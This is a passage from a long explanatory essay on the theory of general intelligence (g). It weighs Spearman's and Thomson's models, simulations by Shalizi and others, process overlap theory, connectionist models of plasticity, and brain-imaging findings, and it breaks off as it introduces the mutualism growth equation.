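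Test-makers' choices cannot plausibly explain all of the positive correlations among tests. Shalizi suspects, roughly, that the people who build test batteries leave out any test that does not correlate with the rest. The blogger Dalliard replied in *Is Psychometric g a Myth?* with a list of batteries whose makers were not trying to find *g*. The makers of the 1989 Woodcock–Johnson battery thought *g* was a statistical artefact, yet the correlations among its 29 subtests were all positive, from .05 to .73. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget devised tasks to find out how all children's thinking develops, not to rank children. When researchers gave 27 of these tasks to 150 children, they also found a strong general factor, although the sample included extra children with mild intellectual disabilities, which tends to inflate correlations. In a study of twins who grew up apart, the twins and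 many of their relatives took 42 tests from three batteries, and all 861 correlations were positive.

The share of variance that *g* explains is much weaker evidence. Shalizi had a computer generate 1,000 random tables of positive correlations among five imaginary tests. On average, a single factor explained 47 per cent of the variance, although no real test scores were involved. AI language models also show a large first factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports one that accounts for 75 per cent of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks.

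A more impressive result comes from comparing *g* across test batteries. If *g* were only an average of the tests in a battery, different batteries might rank people quite differently. In 2004 Wendy Johnson and colleagues found that the general factors from three batteries, taken by the same people, were perfectly correlated. They repeated the comparison in *Still just 1 g* (2008) with 500 Dutch seamen and five batteries, which included many tests of perception and dexterity and few verbal ones. Nearly all the correlations between the general factors were at least .95. The exceptions involved Cattell's Culture Fair Test, which consists of four very similar sets of pattern puzzles, and the lowest was .77.

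A battery needs some length and variety. Major notes that the agreement is close to perfect for batteries of eleven or more tests and weaker for shorter ones. These figures are for the factors estimated by a statistical model, which leaves out the measurement error in actual scores. People's overall scores on two different IQ tests typically correlate at about .8, so a person can easily score a few points higher on one than on the other.

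### What test scores predict

Scores also predict outcomes years after the test. According to Deary and colleagues, scores at about age 11 have correlated as high as .8 with national examination results at 16. Correlations with performance at work are moderate, and somewhat higher in more complex jobs. A 15-point advantage in youth is associated with a 20 to 25 per cent lower risk of dying, or of developing various serious illnesses, over the following decades. The correlation between childhood scores and mortality is only about .15 to .20, so scores account for 2 to 4 per cent of the variance.

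Most of this predictive power seems to come from what the tests have in common. In one large British study that Dalliard cites, *g* at age 11 predicted results in all 25 school subjects about five years later. It explained 59 per cent of the variance in mathematics, the most of any subject, and 18 per cent in art and design, the least. Verbal ability explained only another 2.2 per cent on average beyond *g*.

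Success at school does not help much in showing how widely intelligence matters, though, because psychologists designed IQ tests to predict it, as the psychiatrist Michael Rutter points out in his introduction to Bock, Goode and Webb's *The Nature of Intelligence* (2000). Kaufman (2012) compared a general factor from cognitive tests with one from tests of school achievement, in samples that included 4,969 children and teenagers, and found an average correlation of .83, which means the two are very close but not the same.

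*g* can predict success in life without being a cause of it. Shalizi imagines combining IQ, physical fitness and ratings of good looks into one score. The combined score would probably predict success better than IQ does, because each ingredient helps a little, but nobody would conclude that a single hidden property makes people clever, fit and handsome. As a trait theorist can fairly object, vocabulary and pattern puzzles have far more in common than puzzles and good looks. But we know that from the tasks themselves, and the predictions would look the same whether or not the abilities shared a single cause.

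### From seven abilities to three levels

Spearman's model failed because some groups of tests correlate more strongly than *g* alone can explain, and Louis Thurstone built his theory on those groups. In 1938 he claimed that his seven primary abilities were independent. Spearman and Hans Eysenck, another defender of *g*, reanalysed Thurstone's data the next year and found that the seven abilities were correlated. Thurstone eventually accepted a general factor above the primary abilities, as *The Bifactor Model Fits Better Than the Higher-Order Model* recounts.

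"Higher level" means that researchers apply factor analysis twice, first to the tests and then to the factors. Suppose vocabulary and reading each load .8 on a verbal factor, two shape puzzles each load .8 on a spatial factor, and the two factors correlate .6. Vocabulary then correlates .64 with reading (.8 × .8) but only .38 with a shape puzzle (.8 × .6 × .8). The verbal and spatial factors account for the extra similarity within each pair of tests, and a higher-order *g* accounts for the .6 correlation between the two factors.

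The American psychologist J. P. Guilford proposed as many as 160 abilities, far more than Thurstone. He reported in 1964 that up to a quarter of the correlations among his tests were indistinguishable from zero. But many of the people he tested were university students, whose scores vary less than those of the general population, and this makes correlations smaller. According to Dalliard, all the correlations Guilford had reported were positive once George Alliger corrected for this and similar problems in 1988.

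Carroll's 1993 reanalysis put *g* and the separate abilities into a single three-level hierarchy, which became the basis of the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model. The middle level, of broad abilities, is still unsettled. *The inter-association between face processing, intelligence, and autistic-like nonverbal communication* counts nine broad abilities and more than 100 narrow ones, while *Beyond Simple Averaging* counts 16 broad ones. Major points out that measuring even ten broad abilities properly would take at least 30 subtests, three for each, and that researchers usually measure only four or five.

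The top level is not quite settled either. In the usual version of Carroll's hierarchy, *g* affects a vocabulary score only through verbal ability. In the rival "bifactor" model, *g* affects every test directly, and the broad abilities account for the remaining similarity among tests. *The Bifactor Model Fits Better Than the Higher-Order Model* finds that the bifactor model fits mental test batteries better in more than 90 per cent of comparisons. Both models contain a general factor, so the result does not support leaving it out. Researchers who agree that *g* is there can still disagree about whether it affects test scores directly or through the broad abilities.

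### Gardner's separate intelligences

The best-known modern opponent of the idea of a single intelligence is the American psychologist Howard Gardner. He proposed several separate intelligences, including linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical and bodily-kinaesthetic. If people's levels of these are independent, tests of them should not correlate. The verbal, reasoning and spatial tests in IQ batteries do correlate, so this prediction fails for three of Gardner's intelligences. The marks in Spearman's table are evidence against the prediction for music too, though school marks are a rough measure of musical talent.

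Ordinary IQ batteries hardly test dancing or athletic skill. Dalliard calls it "semantic obfuscation" to count them as intelligence, but that is an argument about the word, and a dancer's control of complicated movements is a real ability whatever we call it. Correlations across people are evidence against abilities varying independently, but they don't rule out separate mechanisms. Gardner could therefore be right that different brain systems handle language and music, even though people who are good at one tend to be good at the other.

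### The same correlations without *g*

Tests can correlate even if no single ability underlies them all. Noahpinion (2013), an economics blog, shows this with two abilities. Suppose reading and calculating are unrelated. Solving arithmetic word problems and interpreting charts each require both, so people who do well at one will tend to do well at the other. If nearly every test draws on both abilities, nearly every pair of tests will correlate, and factor analysis will produce a *g* that is neither reading nor calculating.

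Godfrey Thomson, a British psychologist, made a similar argument with a very large number of abilities. He started with dice experiments, which he published in 1916, and later proposed that the mind contains many small elements that he called bonds. He never said definitively what they were, but he thought some might be inherited and others might come from education.

Imagine a mind with 1,000 bonds, all equally important. They are independent, so a person who is strong in one is no more likely than anyone else to be strong in another. Each test uses a random selection of bonds, and a person's score is the sum of his or her strengths in the bonds that the test uses. Suppose vocabulary uses a share of .64, or 640 bonds, and pattern puzzles use .49, or 490 bonds. The correlation follows in three steps:

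1. Because the selection is random, about 49 per cent of vocabulary's 640 bonds should also be among those that the puzzles use. That makes about 314 shared bonds.
2. When independent quantities are added up, their variances add up too. If each bond contributes one unit, the variance of vocabulary scores is 640 and that of puzzle scores is 490. Only the shared bonds make the two scores rise and fall together, so their covariance is 314.
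3. A correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the two variances multiplied together. The square root of 640 × 490 is 560, and 314 ÷ 560 is .56.

If there are *N* bonds and two tests use shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of them, the same steps give *p*₁*p*₂*N* ÷ √(*p*₁*N* × *p*₂*N*). The *N* cancels, so the expected correlation is √(*p*₁ × *p*₂). If the digits test uses a share of .36, its expected correlation is .48 with vocabulary and .42 with the puzzles.

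These are the same correlations that Spearman's model gave with loadings of .8, .7 and .6. They match because each share is the square of the corresponding loading, and any set of positive loadings can be turned into shares in the same way. Someone who has only the correlations therefore cannot know whether one general factor or a thousand unrelated processes produced them. In *Measuring mental capacity*, Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary worked out how to fit Thomson's model to real scores. They call the two models "statistically indistinguishable" but say the models imply radically different accounts of how the brain works.

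Adding more tests does not help decide between Spearman's and Thomson's explanations. A test that uses a quarter of the bonds would correlate .40, .35 and .30 with the other three, just as Spearman's fourth test did, so it passes his check. That test could also come from a different battery. Dalliard presents the agreement of *g* across batteries as evidence against Thomson, but Thomson's model also predicts this agreement if the tests in every battery draw at random on the whole pool of bonds. A narrow battery like Cattell's four sets of puzzles might draw on only part of the pool, which would explain why it agrees less well with the others.

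### Whether the bonds model is just *g* in pieces

Tredoux (2025), in *A gaggle of g's*, goes through the derivation and concludes that Thomson had only restated Spearman. Tredoux argues that if a bond can contribute to any test at all, it is already a small piece of general ability, so dividing *g* into pieces does not get rid of it. Tredoux also objects to Thomson's claim that chance alone produces the pattern, because Thomson's model assigns each test a fixed share of the bonds.

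The objection about chance is fair, but the two theories still differ in what they imply about people. In Spearman's theory, two people with the same high *g* have the same amount of one thing. In Thomson's, two people with the same total can have quite different strengths, and improving a single bond would help only with the tests that use it.

Thomson himself wavered. In an obituary of Spearman he wrote, "Probably there is a general factor of intelligence", though he doubted it would prove to be anything physical. In 1950 he said the dispute would disappear if everyone agreed that factors were only statistical coefficients, perhaps no more real than an index of the cost of living. He dropped these concessions from the next edition of his book, in 1951.

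Most psychologists came to prefer Spearman's view, and for decades few paid much attention to Thomson's. *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009) revived it, and other researchers have since developed it further.

### A general factor from 2,766 independent abilities

Shalizi turned Thomson's idea into a simulation. He created 11 tests, the number in a widely used adult IQ battery of the time. Each test used between 1 and 500 abilities from a common pool of 500, plus up to 500 others that no other test used, for a total of 2,766 independent abilities. Shalizi then gave 1,000 imaginary people random levels of every ability, added up their scores with a little random error, and ran an ordinary factor analysis.

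Shalizi made up scores for 11 tests using 2,766 abilities. No general ability produced the scores, and only three of the abilities went into all 11 tests. Even so, one factor described 48 per cent of the variance, with loadings from .42 to .96, and a standard statistical check showed no sign that a second factor was needed. This first result was higher than usual, though. When he repeated the procedure a thousand times, drawing new sets of abilities for the tests each time, the factor described 29 per cent of the variance on average, below the 40 per cent that Carroll found in real batteries.

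Shalizi did not think the mind works like this. The simulated scores also fit a single factor too well, which he considered a bigger problem than the lower average. Real IQ batteries need additional factors for verbal ability, memory and so on. He concluded only that a general factor in the scores is not evidence of a general ability in the people. He compared factor analysis to a stopped clock, which may happen to show the right time but can't be used to find out what time it is.

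Dalliard replies that tests correlate even when their makers did not want them to, which is true. The simulation does not depend on this, however, because it starts from correlated tests and is meant to show what could have caused the correlations. Dalliard also argues that the case for *g* includes much more than correlations among tests, such as evidence from genetics and attempts to train people. That is a fair criticism of an essay that said there was hardly any other case for *g*, but the evidence has to be judged separately.

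Dalliard says that even if the bonds model is right, people still differ along a general dimension, just as they differ in height although height is the sum of the lengths of many bones. This is true, but by making this comparison Dalliard concedes Shalizi's point, because a person's height does not cause the length of their shin. If *g* is like height in this respect, it is a formative factor, a useful total of the scores that does not cause them.

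In his notes on *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010), Shalizi later suggested a way to tell the theories apart. If one factor were responsible for everything except random error, people's error-free scores would lie along a straight line on a graph with one axis for each test, whereas thousands of bonds would scatter them in every direction. But Spearman's theory also includes an ability specific to each test, and lasting differences in those abilities would scatter the scores too, so the method might not reliably distinguish his theory from Thomson's.

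### Three objections to the bonds model

Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck argued that Thomson's theory conflicts with three facts about tests and brains. Van der Maas and colleagues summarise these objections but are not certain that the facts are as well established as Jensen and Eysenck thought.

**Some narrow tests have high loadings.** In the bonds model, a test with a high loading must use a large share of the mind's bonds. Raven's matrices contain only abstract patterns, yet their loading is about .8, which would mean they use 64 per cent of all bonds. One answer is that narrow content can still require many processes. To solve a hard pattern, a person has to notice which features change, hold several rules in mind and reject answers that are nearly right.

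This answer works less well for very simple tasks. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes a study of 55-year-olds in which intelligence test scores correlated −.49 with the time taken to make a simple choice among four responses. The correlation is negative because quicker people scored higher. If the test is a good stand-in for *g*, making that choice would use about a quarter of all the bonds in the mind, which is hard to believe. The average correlation across many studies was only −.22, or 5 per cent of the variance, but this is probably an underestimate because many of the samples varied too little in ability.

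**Some tests that look unrelated correlate more strongly than tests that look alike.** Jensen gave the example of vocabulary, which correlates quite highly with block design, a test in which people copy patterns using coloured blocks. Repeating digits forwards correlates only modestly with repeating them backwards, although the two tasks must have a lot in common. Thomson's supporters could say that vocabulary and block design must share more bonds than they seem to, but Jensen pointed out that this argument is circular if the correlation is the only evidence that they share them.

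Thomson's original model does not need this defence. When tests select bonds at random, the correlation between two tests depends only on the share of bonds each selects, not on whether the tests look alike. In one Scottish sample, vocabulary had a loading of .83 and block design .70, so both Spearman's model and Thomson's predict a correlation of about .58. The actual correlation was .45. Two digit tests with loadings of .5 would correlate only .25 in either model. Jensen's objection applies only if similar tests share more bonds than other tests do, which is more realistic but was not part of Thomson's original model.

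**Brain damage can destroy one ability and spare another.** This is the most serious objection to random selection. With the Scottish loadings, block design would use 49 per cent of all bonds, and so about 49 per cent of those that vocabulary uses. An injury that destroyed everything needed for block design should also ruin a person's vocabulary. Yet Jensen noted that brain damage sometimes severely impairs one ability without apparent harm to others that normally correlate highly with it. He compared the brain to two electric motors that run on the same battery. Both motors slow as the battery runs down, but one can break without affecting the other.

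A common cause can be consistent with damage to a single ability, but researchers still have to find that cause. Shalizi notes that studies of brain damage have revealed many specific connections between abilities, none of which factor analysis predicted. Jensen's objection rules out a mind in which every test uses an arbitrary selection of interchangeable parts, but it leaves open a mind with specialised parts, some of them shared by many tests.

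### Process overlap theory

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed process overlap theory in 2016. According to the theory, a test item requires some processes specific to one kind of material, such as words or shapes, and some "executive" processes that are useful for almost any task, such as keeping a goal in mind and ignoring distractions. On this account, tests correlate mainly because they draw on overlapping sets of executive processes, and two verbal tests correlate more strongly because they also share verbal processes. No single process is necessary for every item on every test.

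This theory avoids some of the problems with Thomson's version. Damage to a spatial process can ruin performance on block design and leave vocabulary intact, while damage to executive processes should affect many abilities at once. Raven's matrices can have a high loading on *g* without using most of the mind, if they rely heavily on executive processes. The theory also produces broad abilities between the tests and *g*, which Thomson's random selection does not.

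Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, state the theory as a formula for the chance that a person gets an item right. For each domain the item needs, such as spatial or executive, they take how far each of the person's processes is above or below the level the item demands, multiply it by a number for how sharply the item separates more able people from less able ones, and add up the results. They convert each domain's total *s* into a probability, 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*s*)), and multiply these probabilities together.

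For example, suppose a pattern puzzle needs two executive processes as well as spatial skill, and the multiplier is 1. If a girl is one unit above the required level on one executive process and one unit below on the other, the differences cancel out and her executive probability is .5. If her spatial probability is .9, her chance of solving the puzzle is .5 × .9, or .45. Perfect spatial skill would raise it only to .5, because strength in one domain cannot make up for weakness in another. Raising her better executive process by two units would lift her chance from .45 to about .79. Even though there are several executive processes, they can therefore act as a bottleneck for many different tests.

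Process overlap theory is weakest in its account of executive processes. Conway and colleagues admit that the original theory did not explain how these processes work, and researchers disagree about what they are and how to measure them. Common attention tasks were designed for experiments and are not very reliable for comparing one person with another. Randall Engle's research group regards the control of attention as a single broad ability, while Akira Miyake's divides it into three functions. If Engle is right, a single ability might account for much of *g*, and process overlap theory would be closer to Spearman's view than to Thomson's.

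## The case for treating the brain as a computational system that learning changes

Process overlap theory does not explain how executive processes work, and more correlations among tests will not settle that question. Researchers who treat the brain as a computational system first ask what a mind has to do to get an answer right, and then ask why some people do it better than others.

### The argument in four steps

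A favourite puzzle of developmental psychologists illustrates the idea. A child looks at a balance scale locked in a level position, with three weights two pegs to the left of the centre and two weights four pegs to the right. The child has to predict which side will drop when the scale is unlocked. The turning force on each side is the number of weights multiplied by their distance from the centre, which gives 6 on the left and 8 on the right, so the right side drops. A child who notices only the number of weights will say left. One who also notices the distances but cannot combine them with the weights has to guess.

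The argument goes like this:

1. What people can do depends on what information their brains can represent (weights alone, or weights and distances) and on what procedures they can apply to it (comparing, or multiplying and then comparing).
2. Learning changes the connections among brain cells, and so changes the representations and the procedures.
3. A ten-year-old's capacities are therefore not just a larger amount of what the same child had at five. Some of them are new.
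4. A description of those capacities says more than one number does, because it tells a teacher which problems the child will get wrong and why.

Hardly anybody disputes the first two steps. OECS, an open encyclopedia of cognitive science, treats all learning as a change in the brain, from remembering an event to learning to read. The last two steps bear on *g*, and some direct evidence supports them. Under the old ratio definition of IQ, a twelve-year-old with an IQ of 75 and a nine-year-old with an IQ of 100 both have a mental age of nine. If one number were enough to describe intelligence, the two should think alike. Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith (2003), in *Connectionist models of development, developmental disorders and individual differences*, cite work by Herman Spitz, who matched children in this way and found that they thought differently. The older children were stronger on tasks that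 needed knowledge, and the younger ones on abstract reasoning.

A trait theorist can mostly account for Spitz's finding. The older children have had three more years to learn facts, and the usual distinction between fluid and crystallised ability explains the rest. The finding shows that one number is not enough to describe intelligence, though two or three might be.

### How changed connections become changed abilities

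Donald Hebb gave the second step its classic form in *The Organization of Behavior* (1949). He proposed that when one nerve cell repeatedly helps to make another fire, the connection between them grows stronger. Cells that are often active together form a group, which Hebb called a cell assembly, and activity in part of the group can then set off the rest. A baby who keeps hearing a certain voice while seeing a certain face will later react to the voice alone as if the face were near. The same change stores a memory and gives the brain a new unit to think with. This was a conjecture in 1949, but in 1973 Tim Bliss and Terje Lømo reported lasting changes of roughly this sort in rabbits' brains.

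Computer models called connectionist networks turn the idea into something that researchers can run. A network consists of simple units joined by connections of different strengths, or weights. Each unit adds up the signals that reach it, multiplying each by the weight of its connection, and passes on a signal of its own. Between the input and the output are internal units, where the network can form its own representations. In the simplest learning rule, the program compares the output with the right answer and changes each weight by

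learning rate × error × input

With a learning rate of .1, an error of .5 and an input of 1, the weight rises by .05. With a learning rate of .2 it rises by .10. (Hebb's own rule needs no right answer, so these networks share his general idea but not his mechanism.)

James McClelland built a network of this kind for the balance scale in 1989. As Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith describe it, the network took in the number of weights on each side and their distances from the fulcrum, and predicted which side would drop. Its connection strengths were random at first and changed with each example. Although each change was small, the model reproduced behaviour that psychologists had taken as evidence of separate stages of reasoning, with a reorganisation of the mind between them.

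At certain ages, practice and teaching help children only so much, which suggests that development involves more than learning. Some modellers therefore let their networks add internal units during training, so that learning changes the weights while development increases the complexity of what the network can represent. Others reply that teaching may have limited effect simply because connections can change only so fast. The third step of the argument holds on either view, since the network ends up with a capacity it did not have at the start.

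The computational view allows for innate structure in the mind. Before training a neural network, a modeller must choose the number of units, their layout, how they respond, how the problem is coded and the learning rule. Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith treat all of these as possible innate features and attribute only the training to the environment.

### Sloman and the idea of an architecture

Describing a person by listing every connection in their brain would be impractical. Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher at the University of Birmingham, wanted to describe minds at a higher level, by their information-processing architecture. An architecture specifies what mechanisms a mind contains, how they are linked and which ones control the others. Sloman developed this approach from *The Computer Revolution in Philosophy* (1978) onwards. In 1984 he urged researchers to explore the "space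 of possible minds", meaning all the architectures that animals, people and machines could have.

*If Intelligence Isn't Binary, What Is It?* (2026), by a former doctoral student of Sloman's writing as luccogzest, contrasts this view with three more familiar ones, which treat intelligence as something a system either has or lacks, as a quantity, or as a profile of abilities. The objection to all three is that they describe performance without explaining it. Two systems could get the same score on a planning test even if one compares possible futures and revises its plan when things change, and the other relies on learned statistical patterns. But knowing how each one works would help to predict which will cope with a problem unlike any they have faced.

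A shorter companion essay by luccogzest, *Beyond “Is AI Intelligent?”*, separates differences of degree, such as holding six items in working memory instead of five, from differences in kind, such as having or lacking a mechanism that can notice when one's thinking is getting nowhere and redirect it. Learning can also reorganise how mechanisms work together. Chess masters keep only some of what is relevant to a game in working memory. According to a theory by Anders Ericsson and Walter Kintsch, long study has given them cues that retrieve the right knowledge from long-term memory almost as quickly. Their ordinary working memory need not have grown, and a test with random digits would probably not measure what they have gained.

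The essays offer a framework but no new data, and luccogzest accepts that nobody yet has a definitive architecture of human-like intelligence. The framework is more useful for comparing people with crows or computer programs than for comparing people with one another. Two healthy adults presumably have much the same mechanisms in much the same arrangement, so they will differ mostly in degree, and a single trait could still account for many of those differences. The psychologist David Perkins, whom luccogzest discusses, allows for this by distinguishing a person's basic neural resources from their knowledge from experience and their strategies for managing their own thinking.

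### A general factor from differences in plasticity

In a 2002 article in *Psychological Review*, the psychologist Dennis Garlick proposed that people may differ in plasticity, the ability of their brains to adapt connections to experience. Such differences could explain why there is a general factor of intelligence even though different intellectual abilities depend on different connections. Someone with more plasticity would develop better connections for every ability. He simulated networks that differed in how readily they adapted their connections, and those that did well on one task also did well on others, producing a general factor.

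A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose two networks each have one part for reading and a separate part for shape puzzles. Each reading lesson closes 2 per cent of the remaining gap to perfect reading in the slower network and 3 per cent in the faster one. After fifty lessons the slower network has mastered 64 per cent of reading (1 − .98⁵⁰) and the faster one 78 per cent. If shape puzzles are harder, so that each lesson closes half as much of the gap, the figures are 39 and 53 per cent. The faster network is ahead on both tasks, although nothing that either network learned about reading helped it with shapes.

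After 300 lessons the gap has almost closed, because both networks have mastered more than 99 per cent of reading. In such a system, plasticity matters most for abilities that nobody has had enough practice to master.

This kind of *g* is a real common cause. It also withstands Arthur Jensen's strongest objection to the bonds model, that brain damage can ruin one ability and spare another, because destroying the part for shapes would leave reading intact. But it differs from the mental power that Edwin Boring imagined. Raising a person's plasticity this afternoon would not improve their score on a test this evening, since the benefit comes only with later learning. Nor is plasticity itself an ability to reason or to understand words. The abilities would be many, separate and learned, and plasticity would explain why the same people tend to be good at all of them.

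The computational view does not rule out a single trait, because any property that affects the whole system, such as speed, memory or learning rate, could be that trait. Researchers then have to find out whether people differ in such a property and whether those differences explain differences in intelligence.

### One setting or many

Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith ask whether there is a "golden" parameter, a single setting that improves a network's performance on any task. They rule out the network's initial weights. Modellers usually set these at random, and some had treated the resulting variation as a source of individual differences. But if a person has separate networks for language and for shapes, good initial weights in one don't make good initial weights in the other more likely.

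That leaves two ways for one setting to have general effects. It could belong to a single mechanism that many tasks use, such as working memory or executive control, or it could be common to many separate mechanisms, as Garlick proposed for plasticity. However, Maryellen MacDonald and Morten Christiansen used networks to argue that what looks like working memory capacity in understanding sentences reflects people's experience with language and how accurately they represent its sounds.

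To look for the second sort of setting, Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith compared two existing models. One imitates how babies respond to new objects, which predicts their later IQ. The other solves letter puzzles such as "If *abc* changes to *abd*, what should *ijk* change to?" Most people answer *ijl*, while *ijd* just copies the letter *d*. The baby model would do better with more internal units, faster learning or units that respond more sharply. The puzzle model does worse when it cannot settle conflicts between rival interpretations. They concluded that the best candidate for a setting common to both was how well a system settles competition among its own signals. This is a suggestion about where to look, since they reasoned from the two designs and did not run a test.

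A later simulation makes a single best setting seem less likely. In *The Genetic Origin of Uneven Cognitive Profiles in Heritable Neurodevelopmental Conditions*, Kohli, Magoulas and Thomas (2026) gave each artificial individual five networks, one for each of five tasks. An individual's five networks all had the same number of internal units, the same learning rate and the same setting for how sharply units respond. The researchers bred populations of 200 individuals for twenty generations, each time choosing as parents those that did best on one chosen task.

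Breeding for any of the three hardest tasks also improved performance on others, which fits the idea of *g*. But breeding for sorting items into categories with exceptions (as penguins are exceptions among birds) made performance on all the other tasks worse. Sorting favoured units that respond sharply, whereas learning arbitrary pairs, like names and faces, favoured units that respond gradually. The hard tasks also favoured *slower* learning, because a network that has to satisfy many constraints does better by changing its weights in small steps. The example of the two networks above left this out by assuming that faster learning is always better. The simulation shows that a system-wide property need not improve performance on every task. But the simulated tasks were small and abstract, and the researchers varied only three settings, so the exact trade-offs may not apply to brains.

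*A neurocomputational model of developmental trajectories of gifted children* (Thomas, 2018) varied sixteen settings of a simulated neural network, giving more than 2 trillion possible networks. The most successful ones tended to have more capacity, more plasticity and less noise, but in different combinations. If people are like this, *g* could reflect properties of the whole brain and still be the sum of many things, and two people might be equally clever because of different advantages.

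### Whether some people learn faster

Garlick's proposal holds only if people differ lastingly in how fast they learn. Han, Thompson and Reber (2025), in *Evaluating Individual Differences in Implicit Perceptual-Motor Learning*, looked for such differences with a computer game. Circles move down a screen towards four targets, and the player presses a key as each circle arrives. The game adjusts its speed until the player gets about 80 per cent right. The researchers do not tell players that many of the circles follow a repeating sequence of twelve. Players' extra accuracy on that sequence, compared with unfamiliar ones, shows how much they have learned without trying to. Players have to learn each new sequence from scratch, so the researchers could measure the same person's learning repeatedly.

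In the largest of four experiments, 165 adults learned twelve sequences over three days. As a group they learned reliably, but a person who learned one sequence well was no more likely than anyone else to learn the next one well. The average correlation between sequences was .03 for learning and .86 for how fast people could play, measured in the same sessions. Playing speed was also related to standard tests of processing speed, while sequence learning was unrelated to working memory or fluid ability.

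If a single learning rate governed all the brain's learning, its effect should have appeared here. This result is therefore evidence against the simplest form of Garlick's idea, though it is not decisive. Each sequence took only a short time to learn, and Han and colleagues point out that a difference too small to detect in a short session could matter over thousands of hours. They also excluded between 19 and 25 per cent of participants for poor performance, mainly to remove people who were not following the instructions, but this may have excluded some slow learners too. Finally, they tested only one kind of unconscious learning, in adults, whereas Garlick's theory is mainly about how children's brains develop.

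### What brain scans show

A property of the whole system should be visible in the brain, and researchers have looked for it in two different forms. In 2007 Rex Jung and Richard Haier reviewed 37 imaging studies and proposed the parieto-frontal integration theory. On their account, areas towards the back and sides of the brain process what a person sees and hears, parietal areas near the top combine it into something more abstract, and frontal areas test possible answers. The theory attributes differences in intelligence partly to differences in these areas and in the fibres that connect them. Textbooks such as Koenigshofer's *Cognition Intelligence and Language as Psychological Adaptations* still include it. The theory describes an architecture of linked stages and locates *g* in particular places.

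Recent work partly supports this view. *Decoding the human brain during intelligence testing* (2025) reports on brain activity while people took an intelligence test. In people with higher scores, two frontal and two parietal regions communicated with a wider range of other brain systems. The total amount of connection between a region and the rest of the brain was unrelated to intelligence.

The rival approach is to study the brain as a whole. Aron Barbey's network neuroscience theory attributes intelligence to a layout that combines dense local clusters with weaker long-distance links, which give the brain flexibility. This layout is called a small world because a few long links connect any two points in a few steps. Barbey's team tested the theory against four others using resting brain scans of 297 students, and it predicted intelligence best, according to the Illinois News Bureau (University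 of Illinois, 2022). *The network architecture of general intelligence in the human connectome* (2026) reports further support, linking *g* to many networks at once, weak long-range connections, regions that steer the activity of others, and a small-world layout.

A large study published at almost the same time suggests the opposite. Petrova (2026) reports in *Global brain efficiency fails to predict general intelligence in large study* that Fiona Molloy, Chandra Sripada and colleagues analysed resting scans of 5,937 children aged nine and ten, and checked the results in 847 adults. They calculated nine properties of the whole network, including its small-worldness and its efficiency, meaning how easily information can travel across it. None was meaningfully related to general ability, and neither was the combination of all nine. But of the sixteen kinds of measure they calculated for individual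 regions, fifteen were related to it. In some regions stronger links with near neighbours in the network went with higher ability, and in others weaker links did.

Many distributed regions and connections matter in both results, so they contradict each other less than they seem to. They do conflict over small-worldness. Molloy's team had a large sample and repeated its analysis in a separate one, so its negative result deserves a lot of weight, at least for brains at rest. It counts against the idea that more intelligent people simply have more efficient brains overall.

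Links with the brain's physical wiring are similarly widespread. *General cognitive function and the brain's structural connectome*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found that 40 to 53 per cent of the connections examined were related to *g*, in every lobe of the brain. Researchers are having more trouble linking particular network properties to particular abilities. *Structural and dynamic functional controllability* (2026) examined measures of how easily a region can steer the brain from one state of activity to another, but the measures overlapped too much for the researchers to assign them confidently to separate kinds of intelligence.

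These findings do not favor either side of the dispute over *g*. If *g* were an index of many capacities, it should be related to many parts of the brain, because each capacity needs its own parts. If *g* came from plasticity or low noise in cells everywhere, the effects should be just as widespread. Scans of this sort map connections and activity, but do not directly measure how readily a person's connections change. Because learning alters connections, a well-connected region may be a reason for someone's success at school or a result of it. Petrova notes that the patterns Molloy's team found probably reflect schooling and family circumstances as well as biology.

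### Whether "computational" is only a metaphor

Nobody can dial a number from memory without having kept the digits somehow, so the brain must store information. A storm can blow down a tree without storing any, so it is not quite fair to doubt that a model of a brain has anything to do with thinking just because a computer model of a storm produces no rain. A sceptic may also point out that people have long compared the brain with the most impressive machine of their day, first clockwork, then the telephone exchange, now the computer.

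The more practical answer is that building a model requires researchers to define their terms precisely, which never happened with Spearman's mental energy. Psychologists have long suggested that clever people have "faster" minds, but Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith point out that a modeller has to decide what is faster. In their analysis, if speed is to make answers better as well as quicker, it may have to mean how quickly signals circulating in a network settle into a stable pattern. "Insufficient processing resources" likewise becomes too few internal units for the complexity of the task.

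Precise proposals can also have consequences that are harder to see in vague ones. For example, more resources can sometimes hurt learning. As a possible model of autism, Ira Cohen gave networks that sort things into categories too many internal units. The networks learned fast at first and then got worse, holding on to details of the examples instead of forming general categories.

The main weakness of such models is that several quite different mechanisms may reproduce the same behaviour. Modellers have reproduced forms of dyslexia by removing internal units, slowing down learning, adding noise, blurring the input and giving the network less training. Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith suspect that researchers often altered whichever settings were most convenient. A successful model therefore shows only that a mechanism could produce the behaviour. The same limit applies to Garlick's networks.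 To show that plasticity makes human abilities correlate, researchers would have to measure it in people without relying on their test scores, and then find more of it in those who do well on many kinds of test.

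## Simulations in which a general factor emerges without a single cause

The general factor in Garlick's simulated networks came from a single property, plasticity. Thomson's bonds model produces correlations without such a property, but they would vanish if psychologists could test each bond separately. In mutualism, a theory proposed by six psychologists at the University of Amsterdam, capacities start out unrelated and become correlated as they help one another grow.

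Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, introduce the idea with lakes. Suppose an ecologist measures the water quality, plants and fish of many small lakes and finds that lakes that do well on one measure tend to do well on the others. Factor analysis would produce a general factor of lake quality. The ecologist could search for a hidden property that good lakes share, but there is a more ordinary explanation, which is that the parts of a lake affect one another. Water plants help to keep the water clear, for instance, and clear water lets in the light that plants need. (Real lakes also contain a lot of competition, so the comparison is only a rough one.)

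Children's capacities also seem to affect one another. Better short-term memory helps a child work out strategies, and better strategies let the child use short-term memory more efficiently.

### The growth equation

The Amsterdam group borrowed equations that biologists use for populations of animals and put capacities in place of species:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ, summed over every capacity j other than i

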